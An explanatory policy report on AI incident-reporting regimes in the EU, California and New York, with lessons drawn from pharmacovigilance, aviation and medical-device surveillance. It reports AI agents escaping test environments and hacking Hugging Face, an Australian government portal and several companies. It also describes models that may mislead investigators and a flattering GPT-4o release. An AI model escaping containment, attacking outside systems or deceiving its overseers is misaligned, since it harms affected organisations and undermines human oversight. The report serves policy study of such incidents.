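| Trigger | Serious incident, as defined in Article 3(49) | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California's |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice adds limits in days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | DIGIT, a state agency that the law created |

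The EU's reporting threshold is lower than California's for most kinds of harm. For example, if a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's serious illness, its provider might have to report it to the AI Office, but probably not to California. The exception is deception by a model, which can be reportable in California before it has hurt anyone. A company that must report the same event to both New York and California will have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

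### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the AI Office. Californian officials said the breach did not meet their reporting threshold. It caused no deaths or injuries, so most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident did not apply.

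Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the EU. Fischer and Presta consider it arguably outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident meets the definition depends on its outcome, which may be a matter of chance. An agent that enters a hospital's network and leaves before anyone is hurt may have got past the same faulty safeguards as one that shuts down the intensive care unit, but only the second clearly requires a report.

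The Act may also not apply to the evaluation. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation and says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope.

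The exemption, however, does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase does not clearly describe a test that reaches the real world by accident. It also covers only activity before release, so it would offer little protection if the agents ran on a model already on sale. The Commission says providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. On this view, the Commission could penalise OpenAI for poor risk assessment even if the breach itself was not a reportable incident.

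In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about breaches by their agents, including whether any EU organisations were affected. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office had already opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, but the Commission's spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

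### Proposals to widen reporting

Companies disclosed several of these breaches late. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

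*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for broader reporting rules. Two of its seven proposals would make companies report near misses, as well as incidents that happen during training, evaluation and internal use. With both changes, a developer could no longer leave an incident unreported because its agent had caused too little harm or had escaped from a test.

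Three more proposals concern evidence. The first is for governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses. The EU does not require outside investigations. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face breach, but the investigation's limited scope left important questions open. Governments would also specify what data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for the agent. The remaining two proposals are to try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, and to make developers plan their fixes. Regulators would check the results of those fixes and ensure that other companies hear the lessons.

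The GovAI brief concentrates on frontier developers. Researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that this is too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to the RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The model's original developer would not normally see such an attack, because the computers' owners are in effect hosting the model.

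Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by an AI system's autonomy, where it runs and the tools it can use, and collect reports from the whole supply chain. They also call for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They worry that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding desired results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, investigators cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did, which strengthens GovAI's case for preserving data.

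Wider reporting would cost more. OpenAI can assign lawyers and engineers to an incident, but a five-person firm that builds an agent on an open-weight model may struggle to. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure that would make reports cheaper to file. This could help with the paperwork, but the firm would still have to notice the incident and work out what happened.

A regulator could also receive more reports than it can read. If companies had to report every blocked attempt to leave a test environment as a near miss, those that test most would send the most reports, and the few important reports would be hard to find. The Code of Practice avoids this by having companies track near misses without reporting each one, but then the AI Office depends on the companies to recognise a dangerous pattern. Requiring reports only when an agent reaches an outside system would be a reasonable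 compromise, and it would have covered the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Matias and Zhang observe that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing only partly solves this, because the facts in the report could still lead the Commission to find a violation and impose a fine. A safe harbour would offer stronger protection, but a careless company might use it to escape penalties by confessing quickly. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot programme is sensible for that reason. Aviation has long protected people who report their own mistakes.

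## How reports become evidence: lessons from drug safety and aviation

A report of harm records someone's suspicion. On its own, it does not establish that the product caused the harm or how often such harm occurs. Drug regulators have worked on both problems for decades in a field called pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harm from medicines already in use. Aviation authorities have also had to work out how to get people to report in the first place.

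### From a side effect to a warning label

More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. In 1938 the US Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, dates duties after sale to 1962, when Congress made companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trials before approval still miss some side effects, because they are limited in size and length and the volunteers may differ from the patients who later take the drug.

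Suppose a woman develops an irregular heartbeat a week after starting a new migraine drug. She, her doctor or the manufacturer sends the regulator a report. Staff then code it by recording the drug and translating the description into a standard medical term, so that "fluttering in my chest" is counted with other reports of the same problem. The FDA also classifies events by how serious they were, whether they were unexpected and whether the drug seems to have caused them.

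The coded report goes into a database, where software searches for signals. A signal is a pairing of a drug and an event that appears more often than it would if the two were unrelated. Specialists investigate by reading the individual reports, looking for other explanations and, where they can, checking medical records. If they conclude the drug is probably responsible, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

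One of the oldest ways to find a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It needs only four numbers:

| | Irregular heartbeat | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)]/[c/(c+d)]. Irregular heartbeat makes up 30 of the migraine drug's 1,000 reports, or 3%, and 1,000 of the 200,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.5%. Dividing 3% by 0.5% gives 6, so irregular heartbeat's share of reports is six times as large for this drug as for the others. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) puts events rather than drugs in the rows, which changes the calculation slightly but also gives about 6 here.

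With 30 heartbeat reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2 to 8.6. If the drug had only 3 such reports out of 100, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would run from about 2 to 18. A regulator that checks thousands of drugs against thousands of events will also find many high ratios by chance. Newer methods control these false alarms better, and some estimate both the strength of each signal and its uncertainty. Tan and colleagues compare two signals, each with an estimated strength of 1.5. The one with a likely range of 1.45 to 1.65 is much more reliable than the one with a range of 1.05 to 4.95, but a simple yes-or-no test would treat them alike.

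The ratio compares reports with other reports, which can hide a real problem. Suppose a news story prompts 5,000 more people to report nausea from the migraine drug. Irregular heartbeat would fall from 3% to 0.5% of the drug's reports, and the ratio from 6 to 1, even though the drug had become no safer. The database also has no records of people who took no drug, so it can reveal an association but cannot prove a cause.

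### From a count to a rate

To estimate the risk to a patient, a regulator needs a denominator, such as the number of people who took the drug. The same applies to AI. Consider an AI scribe, a product that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. In this invented example, the vendor replaces version 1 with version 2, and more hospitals start using it:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
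|---|---|---|
| Errors that doctors reported | 40 | 60 |
| Notes drafted | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Reported errors per 10,000 notes | 2 | 1 |
| Share of errors that doctors report | 10% | 5% |
| Actual errors per 10,000 notes | 20 | 20 |

Reported errors rose by half with version 2, but the number of notes tripled, according to the vendor's usage data. The rate of reported errors therefore fell by half, which suggests version 2 is better. But doctors who have grown used to the product may report fewer of its mistakes. If they now report one error in 20 instead of one in 10, the product has not improved. A hospital could estimate the share of errors that doctors report by checking a random sample of notes against recordings of the appointments.

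For a general chatbot, the analyst must also choose the right denominator. If the chatbot had 100 million conversations, fifty reports of dangerous advice about medicines amount to 0.5 per million. If only 2 million of those conversations were about medicines, the more useful rate is 25 per million. Gailmard and colleagues therefore include the frequency of different types of prompt, as well as the extent of a model's deployment, among the figures needed to interpret reports. Without such figures, a regulator could still use drug safety's proportional reporting ratio. It could check, for example, whether self-harm accounts for a larger share of complaints about one chatbot than about the rest. This would require a shared database with standard codes, and a burst of publicity could distort the result, as it does for drugs.

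### How well reporting works for drugs

Drug and vaccine databases have revealed many side effects that nobody had found before approval. Their main weakness is that many events are never reported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports of adverse reactions to vaccines. If companies and doctors fail to file required reports in a field with decades of practice, an AI regulator should not assume that a new reporting requirement will produce complete figures.

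Estimating how much harm goes unreported requires a count that is separate from the reporting database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US authorities. Harm from AI is often much harder to notice than a bird in an engine, so reporting of it is likely to be less complete.

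Regulators also need people to investigate the reports they receive. Since 1998, academics in a project called RADAR have worked with US regulators to examine individual cases. They found adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and their work led to changes in drug labels. Such work is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues note that running a compulsory incident reporting system and reviewing the reports could cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far greater.

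### Does the comparison hold for AI?

A company can change an AI model overnight, unlike a drug's active ingredient, which stays the same for years. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. A regulator that waited months for enough reports might end up investigating a model no longer in use. Reports would need to arrive quickly and record the date and model version. Gailmard and colleagues point to US rules that require developers of automated driving systems to submit accident data within one day. Vaccine researchers use statistical methods that test for a signal repeatedly as data arrive.

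Another difference is that a drug has a limited set of approved uses, while people use a chatbot for anything from tax returns to grief. Bommasani and colleagues reply that regulators do not need to predict every way a product could fail, because they can define reportable events by the result, such as an injury or a financial loss. Wei and Heim offer pesticides as a precedent for harm spread across many places. Farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals, laboratories and most US states all help report it. Gailmard and colleagues would similarly send AI reports to the agencies that already supervise each sector, so aviation authorities would handle an AI failure in a cockpit.

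Attribution is a harder problem. A doctor can usually list the medicines a patient takes. Someone who made a bad financial decision after months of conversations with a chatbot may not connect the two, and an investigator could not easily tell what the person would have done without the chatbot. One advantage with AI is that, if the company kept its logs, an investigator can read exactly what the model wrote and give it the same prompt again, although the answer may differ. This helps establish what the model did, but not how it affected the user.

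The lack of exposure data may be the easiest gap to close. Drug-report databases also contain little information on how many people took each medicine, so the FDA uses health-insurance records in a separate system called Sentinel. For hosted AI models, usage figures already exist, and the problem is getting access to them.

Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring developers to report a narrow list of severe events, and let users report other harms voluntarily. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends much the same, but it is not independent support, since Gailmard and two of her co-authors also worked on it. Three of the Stanford researchers add in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that because social media companies were not required to report harms systematically, policymakers were largely unaware of emerging risks until a crisis occurred.

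A narrow list would keep the workload manageable, but one of the main reasons for collecting reports is to find harms that nobody expected. Those would have to come in through voluntary reporting, which suffers from under-reporting and incomplete information. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their approach initially prioritizes more speculative harms, but say that this does not make existing harms such as bias less important.

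### AI medical devices

AI products that diagnose or monitor patients offer a more direct test than drugs, because many already fall under reporting rules for medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Compulsory reporting produces most of the information, but it also makes regulators depend heavily on what manufacturers notice and how they describe it.

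Incident reporting may suit a pump that stops working better than software that misses a tumour. The software gives no sign of malfunction, and the doctor may discover the mistake only when the patient returns months later. Even then, the doctor may blame the disease or their own judgement.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. According to Medical Device Network, 65% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the existing requirements for post-market surveillance were sufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is not a reliable measure of opinion among people who work with healthcare AI.

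The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) has chapters on regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and transparency. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, adds that the Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. The Commission also wants public safety information that builds on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles for medicines, and a proportionate way to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Telling patients would also help with reporting, since they cannot report an AI product they do not know about.

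The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it has yet to carry out most of them. The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) describes post-market surveillance as a focus of that phase.

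England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has begun to examine the use of ambient voice technology, which includes AI scribes, in hospitals. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, is quoted in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) as saying that use of the technology is accelerating before people fully understand its effects on patient safety. She also calls for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns.

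### Collecting reports from the people affected

Dai and colleagues propose such a method, which they call aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. The organisation that runs the scheme combines these reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when a worrying pattern emerges. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

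Dai and colleagues give the example of VAERS, the existing US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group. The same approach could reveal that a lending algorithm treats one group of applicants unfairly, but only if people include personal details in their reports.

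The medical-scribe example comes from a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on the drafts. A hospital might find, for example, that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. It cannot repair the software, but it could then warn its clinicians and send the evidence to the vendor. In the actual study, researchers grouped past comments and found types of error that might affect patient safety. They did not analyse comments as they arrived or correct for differences in how clinicians gave feedback.

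Combining reports matters because a company can resolve complaints one by one without fixing their common cause. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in the bureau's complaint database, though academics have found problematic trends in it.

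The method has serious limits. People may submit false reports to damage a product, as they do with online reviews, or may not know that they can report. Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer can investigate and fix its own model but may ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside group is more independent but has less information and often relies on temporary funding. Mozilla, for instance, collected data from YouTube users and found that the site's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

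In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A government form for AI complaints would probably miss most of them unless companies that sell AI products had to forward the complaints they received.

### Learning from mistakes and punishing them

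Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely manage both to help an industry learn and to hold companies accountable. The two goals conflict because a regulator has to reassure people to get candid accounts of their mistakes, but has to be able to punish them to deter carelessness. Accountability can work, since one study they cite found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when US states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the Commission both receives incident reports and can fine the companies that file them.

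Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has established a comparable figure for AI, but if the proportions are roughly similar, a law that covers only deaths and injuries will miss most of the warnings. Wei and Heim find general agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

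The best-known system of this kind is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The aviation regulator, the FAA, involved the industry in designing it. The space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. For AI, a technical body with no power to issue fines, such as the UK AI Security Institute, might therefore receive franker reports than a regulator would.

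However, confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will take part. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers could also decline to take part, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while the AI industry has almost no unions. A voluntary AI scheme would need to give companies something useful in return, such as early warnings from competitors' near misses, and governments might have to require companies to let employees take part.
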